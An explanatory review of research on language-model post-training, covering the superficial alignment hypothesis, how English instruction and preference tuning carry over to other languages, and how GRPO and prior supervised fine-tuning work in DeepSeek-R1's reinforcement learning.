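In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training.

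### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The prompts varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and than that of text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. Because text-davinci-003 had a different base model, the comparison with it shows that careful supervised training could compete with an RLHF model, but not that RLHF adds nothing.

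The researchers also judged LIMA's responses excellent for 9 of 20 prompts that had no similar example in the training data, compared with 25 of 50 in a random sample of test prompts.

LIMA's original fine-tuning data contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in ten test conversations 15 of the model's 42 responses failed. After the team retrained the model with 30 such conversations added, 1 of 46 failed. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach conversation from scratch, so this is good evidence that the model had learned most of this ability in pretraining.

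The evidence that more data doesn't help is weaker. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness. But the extra examples came from the same source, and helpfulness ratings don't show whether the model got better at mathematics. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, similarly objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark tests.

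### Prompting a base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether base models need tuning at all. They first generated responses to 1,000 requests with Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. At each position in a response, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, and had it predict the next token. The chat model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the models differed, the chat model's token was often stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", or part of a refusal.

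This test made the task easier for the base model, because it always continued text that the chat model had written. A few differing choices can also matter a lot. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change.

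Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models on their own. Their method, URIAL, puts general guidance and three sample questions with polished answers before every request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5. The Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's own SFT version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with URIAL (4.33) than after RLHF (4.47).

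These results did not carry over well to newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. The table shows the scores for Llama-3-70B.

| Version | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Meta's post-trained model | 8.96 | 8.51 |

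The gap on follow-ups is large partly because each sample conversation in the prompt had only one exchange. Adding a second exchange raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With good examples, the two methods did about equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

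They also found that base models could do surprisingly well without any examples. With a repetition penalty and the most probable token always chosen, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first questions with no examples and 6.99 with URIAL. Showing it only the three sample answers gave 6.94, almost the full benefit. Showing it only the questions gave 5.90, which was worse than no examples. The benefit seems to have come mainly from showing the model what an answer looks like.

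### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing the model's parameters. They took LIMA's data, including the 30 conversations, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of each response given its instruction, $p(y \mid x)$. Their method, *response tuning*, raises only the probability of the response on its own, $p(y)$. The model might learn from a tiramisu recipe that recipes are good responses, but it never learns from this data that someone asked for one.

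The researchers then gave the model ordinary instructions and compared its responses with those of a model tuned on the full data. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. A few responses began by restating the instruction, but removing most of these restatements made almost no difference in a test with OLMo-7B. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), another team found that response-only training also led models to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as ordinary instruction tuning did.

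This may work because the base model can already match responses to instructions, even though it rarely produces such responses itself. Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the models gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The untuned Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%.

Suppose a base model, asked for a tiramisu recipe, writes one once in a thousand attempts and a poem once in a million. Otherwise it writes further requests. If response tuning makes both the recipe and the poem 10,000 times as likely relative to further requests, the model will write a recipe about 91% of the time and a poem about 0.1% of the time. The training data didn't need to show which response was right, because the base model was already more likely to write the recipe than the poem.

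### Training on a single task

In their other main experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained separate models on five narrow datasets, then tested them all on general instructions. One dataset consisted of 571 requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. If models mainly need to learn what good responses look like, training them only on poems should make them bad at everything else. The table shows how often each model beat an instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

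| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an explanation in prose. The one trained on chess replied with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all games open with one of a few moves. The mathematics model answered similar problems in the style of its training data, but on most other requests the only trace of that training was an irrelevant number at the end.

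Specialist training therefore doesn't always limit a model to one task, although the usual argument for RLHF assumes it does. But these models were still much worse than the instruction-tuned ones, which had trained on only about 1,000 examples.

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that very simple changes were enough to make a base model follow instructions. They tested this with three handwritten rules that adjusted Llama-2-7B's token probabilities without training. One made the response more likely to end as it got longer, another penalised repetition, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules the model won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than it did after training on mathematics. Many of its answers were coherent but not very good.

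These results would be less surprising if the models had already seen instructions and responses in their pretraining data, where many developers now include them. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2. They found similar results for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, though ordinary web pages also contain many questions with answers.

### What instruction tuning changes

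*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of tuning Llama-2 models: full fine-tuning, which can adjust every parameter, and LoRA, which trains far fewer. After LoRA, the models mostly chose the same tokens as the base model, except near the start of each sentence. Using 52 or 326 times as much data didn't significantly improve their responses.

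Full fine-tuning changed the responses more than LoRA did, but often for the worse. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than models fully tuned on 326,000. When the fully tuned models made errors, they had often copied the wrong words from a similar training example.

Ghosh and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not improve knowledge or skills. This is too broad, since they tested only publicly available datasets, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat outperformed all their models. They attributed its lead to RLHF or better instruction data, so better post-training might still help. Longpre and colleagues also obtained gains by adding more tasks, which is evidence against the general conclusion.

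In a related argument, Lu and colleagues (2024) attributed *emergent abilities* to *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Emergent abilities are those that large models have without specific training and smaller models lack. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments and found that base models could not solve the test tasks without examples. Instruction-tuned models could solve many of them without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that models could solve through in-context learning. Lu and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning lets a model use the same mechanism without being shown examples.

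Some of the same researchers followed this up in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), where they instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with their base models. The tuned models tended to do well on the tasks where their base models, given examples in the prompt, also did well. The researchers took this as evidence that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do.

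A correlation can't establish such a limit, because a tuned model could be far better on every task and still do worst on the same tasks. In-context learning may explain much of what instruction-tuned models do, but tuning can achieve more than a few examples in a prompt. In the FLAN experiments, tuning raised accuracy on an inference test where examples in the prompt had not.

### Good style and correct answers

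*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on questions with right answers. One copy of Llama-3-8B was trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths word problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%.

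Human judges can mistake good style for accuracy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training open models to imitate proprietary ones improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but not their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these shortcomings. LIMA's main results also came from crowd workers, so they are better evidence of the model's style than of its accuracy.

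Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at what improved as they added training data. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but mistakes in reasoning continued to fall with thousands. Accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it contradicts the idea that a few examples are always enough. But these models were trained and tested on the same kind of task, so the results don't show that more examples would help with unseen tasks.

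The same team tested new knowledge using 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B was pretrained. One version of the model had already been trained to answer questions in several steps, using older facts. The table shows accuracy on questions that combine a news event with another fact, such as the name of a singer's father.

| How the model received the news | Base model | Model trained on multi-step questions |
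|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 37% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the news taught both models some new facts. The multi-step training did little to help the model learn them this way, since its lead over the other model grew only from 15 points to 18. It helped much more when the news was in the prompt, giving a lead of 37 points. Post-training can therefore improve how well a model uses information, as well as how it presents an answer.

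Style and ability are also hard to separate, because a change of style can improve mathematics if "style" includes writing out the working. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), researchers transferred only what they considered the superficial part of post-training to a base model. The model then organised its answers step by step, which made them more accurate.

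### How much information post-training adds

Part of the dispute comes from vague words such as "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a more exact version. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

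Here $P$ is a program that can use the model. It might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all of which count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked.

The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following on models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, about 90,000 times the size of that program.

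Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it from a base model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs achieved the same scores. Both sides can therefore be partly right, since an ability can be within reach after pretraining and still take a lot of post-training to use reliably. A short program can also be hard to find, just as a four-digit code may take thousands of guesses. The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it.

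### Chain-of-thought or RLHF

Pretrained models fine-tuned only on poems could follow other instructions to some extent, even though their post-training included no written reasoning or human preferences. So neither chain-of-thought nor RLHF is needed to explain why a model can attempt an unfamiliar task, though they may explain why some models do such tasks well.

For mathematics, the case for chain-of-thought is stronger, because researchers have measured its benefits in correct answers. The worked solutions that raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy were a form of CoT fine-tuning, although Raghavendra and colleagues did not separate the effect of the written steps from that of practice with mathematics. Much of the evidence for RLHF consists of preferences between responses, which can reward a pleasing style even when the answer is wrong. RLHF may also improve accuracy, but win rates alone can't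 show this. *EvoLM* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or amplifies those from pretraining.

Post-training a model in English might be enough to make it answer questions in Norwegian, but only if its pretraining text included enough Norwegian for it to write the language well.

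## 2022 to early 2025: Whether tuning in English carries over to other languages

Researchers first used supervised tuning alone to test whether English post-training carries over to other languages. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from two families of base models. BLOOM, a left-to-right decoder with up to 176 billion parameters, was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. mT5, an encoder-decoder with up to 13 billion parameters, was trained on text in 101 languages. The team tuned copies of both on three collections.

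| Collection | Language of the tasks | Language of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| P3, the data behind T0 | English | English |
| xP3 | 46 languages (39% of the data is English) | English |
| xP3mt | The same as xP3 | Mostly machine-translated to match the task |

The models tuned on xP3 are called BLOOMZ and mT0. As with T0, the team held out inference, sentence completion and pronoun resolution for testing.

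Tuning BLOOM on the English-only dataset P3 improved its sentence completion scores in other languages by over 50%. The tuning data included neither the task nor these languages, though BLOOM's pretraining text did include the languages. Untuned BLOOM scored close to chance on these prompts, so part of the gain may have come from learning to respond to such questions at all.

Models tuned on xP3 did even better, but this doesn't show how much the extra languages helped, because xP3 also added new kinds of task, such as translation and programming. These models also outperformed P3-tuned models on English tasks, which the team attributed to the additional tasks and prompts.

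The language of the instructions mattered most on XNLI, a set of inference questions in many languages. The table shows average accuracy. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | English instructions | Instructions translated by people |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 53.0 | 40.4 |
| BLOOM tuned on xP3mt | 49.0 | 43.9 |
| mT0 | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| mT5 tuned on xP3mt | 51.3 | 46.9 |

BLOOMZ was much better at judging a pair of French sentences when the question about them was in English rather than French. Training on machine-translated instructions narrowed the gap but made BLOOM somewhat less accurate with English instructions. On a test of choosing a story's ending, translating the instructions lowered BLOOMZ's score by less than a point.

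In all these tests the model only had to choose between given answers. BLOOMZ was worse at writing, because most of its training responses were very short. A version with 7.1 billion parameters scored 0 on BLEU when translating long documents between English and French, and 9 when the team forced it to write at least 768 tokens.

### Languages missing from pretraining

BLOOMZ also improved on XNLI in languages that BLOOM's developers had not meant to include, such as Thai, Greek and Turkish. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the models were learning abilities that don't depend on a particular language. But when they ran a language detector over 1% of the pretraining documents, they found traces of these unintended languages. Japanese made up 0.54% of the sample, often in documents labelled as English. Thai made up only 0.006%, which would still come to about 20 million tokens in the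 whole corpus.

The team also considered whether a model could answer XNLI questions without understanding the language, since a sentence that follows from another often resembles it. In Thai, turning the first sentence into the second took an average of 79 single-character edits when the second followed from the first and 82 when it contradicted it. That difference is probably too small to explain the results.

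mT0 provides a useful comparison, because mT5's pretraining text did include the languages that BLOOM's had left out, and mT0 had no tuning in them either. The table shows accuracy with English instructions for the largest models.

| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, tuned languages | BLOOMZ, other languages | mT0, tuned languages | mT0, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 50.0 | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
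| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | 50.0 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| XNLI (inference) | 33.3 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

On story endings, BLOOMZ and mT0 did equally well in the languages they were tuned on, but mT0 was almost 18 points ahead in languages they weren't tuned on. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than their pretraining languages. Still, it suggests that leaving a language out of tuning hurts a model much less than leaving it out of pretraining. XNLI is the exception, since BLOOMZ's score there suggests a better understanding of unfamiliar languages than its scores on the other tests do.

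### A few examples in other languages

Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how models handle the open-ended requests that people make of chatbots. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used such requests to tune PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They machine-translated 4,640 English examples, including LIMA's 1,000, into 11 other languages and tuned a separate model on each of the 12 versions.

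A larger PaLM 2 model compared the responses. A model's score in a language is the percentage of comparisons it won against the model tuned only in that language. Ties count as half a win, so 50 means equal quality. Tuning in any one language helped in the others, and tuning in English gave the highest average score. Even the model with the lowest average, which was tuned in Hindi, scored over 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages.

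Replacing just 40 of the English examples with examples in the other 11 languages substantially improved the scores in those languages. Fewer than four examples per language are far too few to teach the model Finnish or Swahili, so it must have learned the languages in pretraining. A second experiment included only five languages besides English, and a similarly small number of examples also improved scores in the six languages left out. When the researchers varied the number of languages but kept the total number of examples fixed, the average score in unseen languages approached 50 with four languages and then levelled off.

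Similarity between languages did not predict how well tuning carried over. Among seven Slavic languages, tuning in Croatian or Czech prepared a model for Russian better than tuning in Serbian did, although Serbian and Russian both use the Cyrillic alphabet. The amount of pretraining text in the tuning language correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much tuning in it helped in other languages. This is compatible with the comparison of BLOOMZ and mT0, which concerns pretraining in the language that the model has to use after tuning.

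English tuning carried over less well in an earlier study, *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023). The researchers machine-translated 52,000 English instructions and responses into eight languages, then compared training methods that used the same amount of computation. They compared nine models, each trained on one language's 52,000 examples, with a single model trained on all 468,000. Using a ninth of that computation, they also compared a model trained on the English data alone with one trained on a random 52,000 examples from all nine languages.

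GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 3, and a separate program changed the score to zero if the answer was in the wrong language. English-tuned models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. They often gave a decent answer in the wrong language. InstructGPT had been similarly inconsistent, answering a French request in French and a Swedish one in English. Tuning on the mixed sample took no more compute than tuning on English and was much more reliable.

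With LoRA, the single multilingual model was usually at least as good as the separate ones. Separate models did better in only 2 of 30 comparisons between models of about 7 billion parameters. When the researchers trained all the parameters of BLOOM at a similar size, separate models were generally better, so it is hard to recommend either approach overall.

PaLM 2 consistently answered in the language of the request, unlike the models in Chen and colleagues' study. Shaham and colleagues suspected that this was because PaLM 2 had more multilingual pretraining than models such as LLaMA. The tuning method may also matter, because English-tuned BLOOM did poorly in Chinese with LoRA but was not far behind the other models with full fine-tuning.

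Chen and colleagues also tested Norwegian, which was in neither their tuning data nor BLOOM's list of pretraining languages. With full fine-tuning, English-tuned BLOOM did about as well in Norwegian as the multilingually tuned version, or better. They warned that this result might be an outlier, and all the Norwegian scores were too low for either model to be much use to a Norwegian speaker.

### Preference training in many languages

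*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports on separate models for 26 languages, trained with either SFT alone or SFT followed by RLHF. The base models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and LLaMA, and the training data was 158,000 machine-translated instructions per language. The SFT-only models were trained on all 158,000. For the RLHF models, 52,000 were used for SFT, 42,000 for the reward model and 64,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on translated multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%.

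| Base model and test | Untuned | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, ARC (school science) | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| BLOOM, HellaSwag | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| BLOOM, MMLU | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| LLaMA, ARC | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| LLaMA, HellaSwag | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaMA, MMLU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

RLHF beat SFT on all six averages, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The advantage was smallest in languages with little text on the web, such as Nepali and Kannada. Each model was tested in the language it was trained in, so these results show how much RLHF can help within a language but don't test whether RLHF in English carries over to other languages.

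The rankings in *Okapi* also came from ChatGPT rather than people. ChatGPT translated the responses into English before ranking them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The translation probably hid some bad writing, since a clumsy Kannada sentence can become a fluent English one.

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, directly tested transfer from English. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model, which had undergone pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They trained one version on 50,000 English prompts and another on 50,000 prompts split equally between English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese.

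The study compared DPO with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates new responses during training and favours those that the reward model scores higher. In this case, RLOO generated two responses for each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Aya 23 in the languages left out of preference training.

| Prompts | Method | Wins | Losses |
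|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. English preference training helped a little in other languages, and reinforcement learning in five languages helped much more. Spreading the 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages did not improve RLOO's average win rate further (54.0%, compared with 54.4% for five). Shaham and colleagues had also found that most of the benefit of supervised tuning came from the first few languages.

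Aya 23 had already had SFT in all of these languages, so they were new only to the preference training. The experiment shows that English RLHF can add something to multilingual SFT. It doesn't show that English RLHF can replace multilingual SFT, or whether more supervised training in English would have helped as much.

### Reward models trained in English

In RLHF, the reward model can be trained in English while the language model is trained in the target language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) tested this kind of transfer on summarisation and dialogue, using a reward model trained in one language to improve responses in another. Human and language-model evaluators both preferred the new responses to the original model's, and sometimes even to those produced with a reward model trained in the target language. The method worked with best-of-N sampling as well as reinforcement learning, so the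 reward model could transfer across languages without any RL updates to the language model.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with ones trained on machine translations of the same pairs. They used two multilingual base models with 3 billion parameters each. On Multilingual RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, they reported that the English-trained models scored 3% to 4% higher on average, with gaps of 2.6 to 6.0 points across Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese.

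The averages combine results that differ widely between kinds of question. The table shows how far the English reward model was ahead of the Chinese one when both were tested in Chinese.

| Category | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −14.0 | −11.1 |
| Difficult chat | +4.1 | +3.1 |
| Safety | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Reasoning | +26.7 | +16.9 |
| Average | +4.6 | +2.8 |

Without the reasoning questions, which are about mathematics and code, the English reward model would be about 2 or 3 points behind on average. It may judge a Python program for a Chinese user better than it judges ordinary conversation, which it may judge poorly. The other reward models also learned from machine-translated text, so the comparison partly measures the damage done by translation. A reward model trained on preferences from Chinese speakers might have done better.

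Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to rank responses for DPO. The English reward models produced models at least as good as the target-language reward models did, with a tie in Chinese. The prompts and responses were already in the target language, so this result supports saving money on preference data but not skipping training in that language.

### How training might carry over

A likely explanation for this transfer is that a multilingual model uses some of the same internal features for different languages. If training in English changes a shared feature, the model's behaviour can change in other languages too. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found direct evidence for this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*.

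"Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages" used DPO on about 25,000 English preference pairs to make models write less toxic text. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. For Llama3-8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure.

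To find out why, the researchers used only English data to look for neurons in mGPT that contributed to toxic text, and found 36 out of nearly 200,000. Some of these neurons raised the probability of related words in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. After DPO, their average activity fell in every language. When the researchers instead reduced the neurons' activity directly, without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Because this intervention changed the text, it is better evidence than a correlation that the neurons contribute to toxicity.

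The effect was weaker in languages that the model aligned less closely with English. To measure alignment, Li, Yong and Bach tested how often they could find a sentence's English translation by comparing the model's internal representations. This success rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech showed the smallest reductions and had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, which again suggests that transfer depends on pretraining.

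Hong and colleagues found that post-training can also disturb these representations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the model's final internal vector for each version. They then calculated

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix formed by the five vectors, with the largest first. If the vectors were identical, $f$ would be 1. If they were equally long and at right angles to one another, it would be 0.2. Training in English left $f$ closest to its original value, while training in Korean raised it most, making the five languages harder to tell apart. Hong and colleagues think this is why the English reward models did better, though they did not test it by changing the representations. Some overlap between languages probably helps training carry over, but too much may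 erase differences that the model needs.

Avoiding toxic words is also easier to transfer between languages than writing good Korean. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly, even to Chinese, so success with one kind of preference doesn't guarantee success with another.

### When English training made answers worse

Preference training on mostly English data can also harm a model's performance in other languages. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-2 models on a broad set of instructions to make Tülu 2, then trained them further with DPO. They tested the models on TyDiQA, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. The questions cover nine languages, including English, Finnish and Swahili. The scores below are F1.

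| Size | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 53.6 | 35.8 |

During the same stage, the largest model's win rate on AlpacaEval's English instructions rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, so a developer who checked only that result would have missed an 18-point loss on TyDiQA.

Some of the loss may come from answer length rather than language, since F1 penalises extra words and preference training often makes answers longer. InstructGPT's plain RLHF version had also lost 14 points on a similar test in English. An average over nine languages can't show whether Tülu 2 became worse at Swahili or just stopped giving short answers.

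Supervised tuning can cause similar losses. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested several public models before and after each stage of post-training. Zephyr, which was trained with SFT and then DPO, got significantly worse on TyDiQA in six of the nine languages. The SFT model that Zephyr started from had already declined in most of them. But no model got significantly worse on a multiple-choice reading test in the same languages.

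Tülu's scores had improved in most languages, and Ryan and colleagues traced this to its SFT data. The developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of the data was in other languages, mostly from conversations that people had shared with ChatGPT. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. Every model got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's. The models differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the non-English examples were responsible, but it fits Shaham and colleagues' finding that a few dozen such examples can make a difference. A model's success in Spanish after "English" tuning may also not be evidence of transfer, since the tuning data may have included Spanish.

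By early 2025, researchers had seen English training carry over to other languages with supervised tuning, DPO and RLHF. BLOOM's English-tuned version had improved in other languages without any preference data, so a model's ability to follow instructions in a new language isn't by itself evidence for RLHF. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RLHF, using comparable English data, and compare them in a language absent from both datasets. Kim and colleagues tested written reasoning in five languages but had no English-trained version for comparison. Most of the studies also relied on multiple-choice questions or on other language models as judges, so they didn't establish whether a native speaker would find the answers natural.

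## 2025: What supervised fine-tuning contributes before reinforcement learning

Nearly all the reinforcement learning described so far started from a model that had already had SFT, so the results couldn't show what the SFT was needed for. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this model and its successor R1, which also had SFT. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes several failed attempts. R1-Zero's reward came from programs that checked its responses, so its results are evidence about RLVR, not RLHF.

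### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats a short cycle. The model first writes a group of rollouts to one question, say eight. A program gives each a reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight are right, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $s$ is about 0.43. Each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

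The algorithm next adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of right rollouts become more likely and those of wrong rollouts less likely. For each token it tries to increase

$$\min\big(w A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $w$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The clip function keeps its value between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. In a right rollout, raising $w$ above $1+\varepsilon$ brings no further gain, which stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much at once. GRPO can also subtract a KL penalty, as RLHF does. The updated model then writes new rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

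Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in useless or mistaken steps on the way to a right answer. The method relies on such steps being less common in right answers than in wrong ones, over many rollouts. When a group has no successes, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, usually needs a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. That prediction is difficult when the reasoning is long, because the model may later correct an early mistake. GRPO instead compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two algorithms on mathematics and reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as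 well after careful tuning. GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computation, because it doesn't use the second network.

### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.001)^8 \approx 0.8\%.$$

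If SFT raises the success rate to 20%, the chance becomes about 83%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the first model would learn something from about 8 and the second from about 830. To match the second model, the first would need almost 1,800 rollouts per question.

SFT raises the success rate by making good solutions more probable. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that the probability of a whole expert solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small improvements per token compound quickly. A model that gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.99 writes exactly that solution about 0.7% of the time. At 0.995 per token, the figure is about 8%. The overall success rate is higher if other solutions are also correct.

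SFT also teaches the model to put its answer where the checker can find it. DeepSeek's program looks for the final answer to a mathematical problem in a specified place, such as a box. A model that solves the problem but gives the result halfway through a paragraph may get no reward. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter saw a similar difficulty when they applied DPO to a base model without SFT, and a small amount of SFT largely fixed it.

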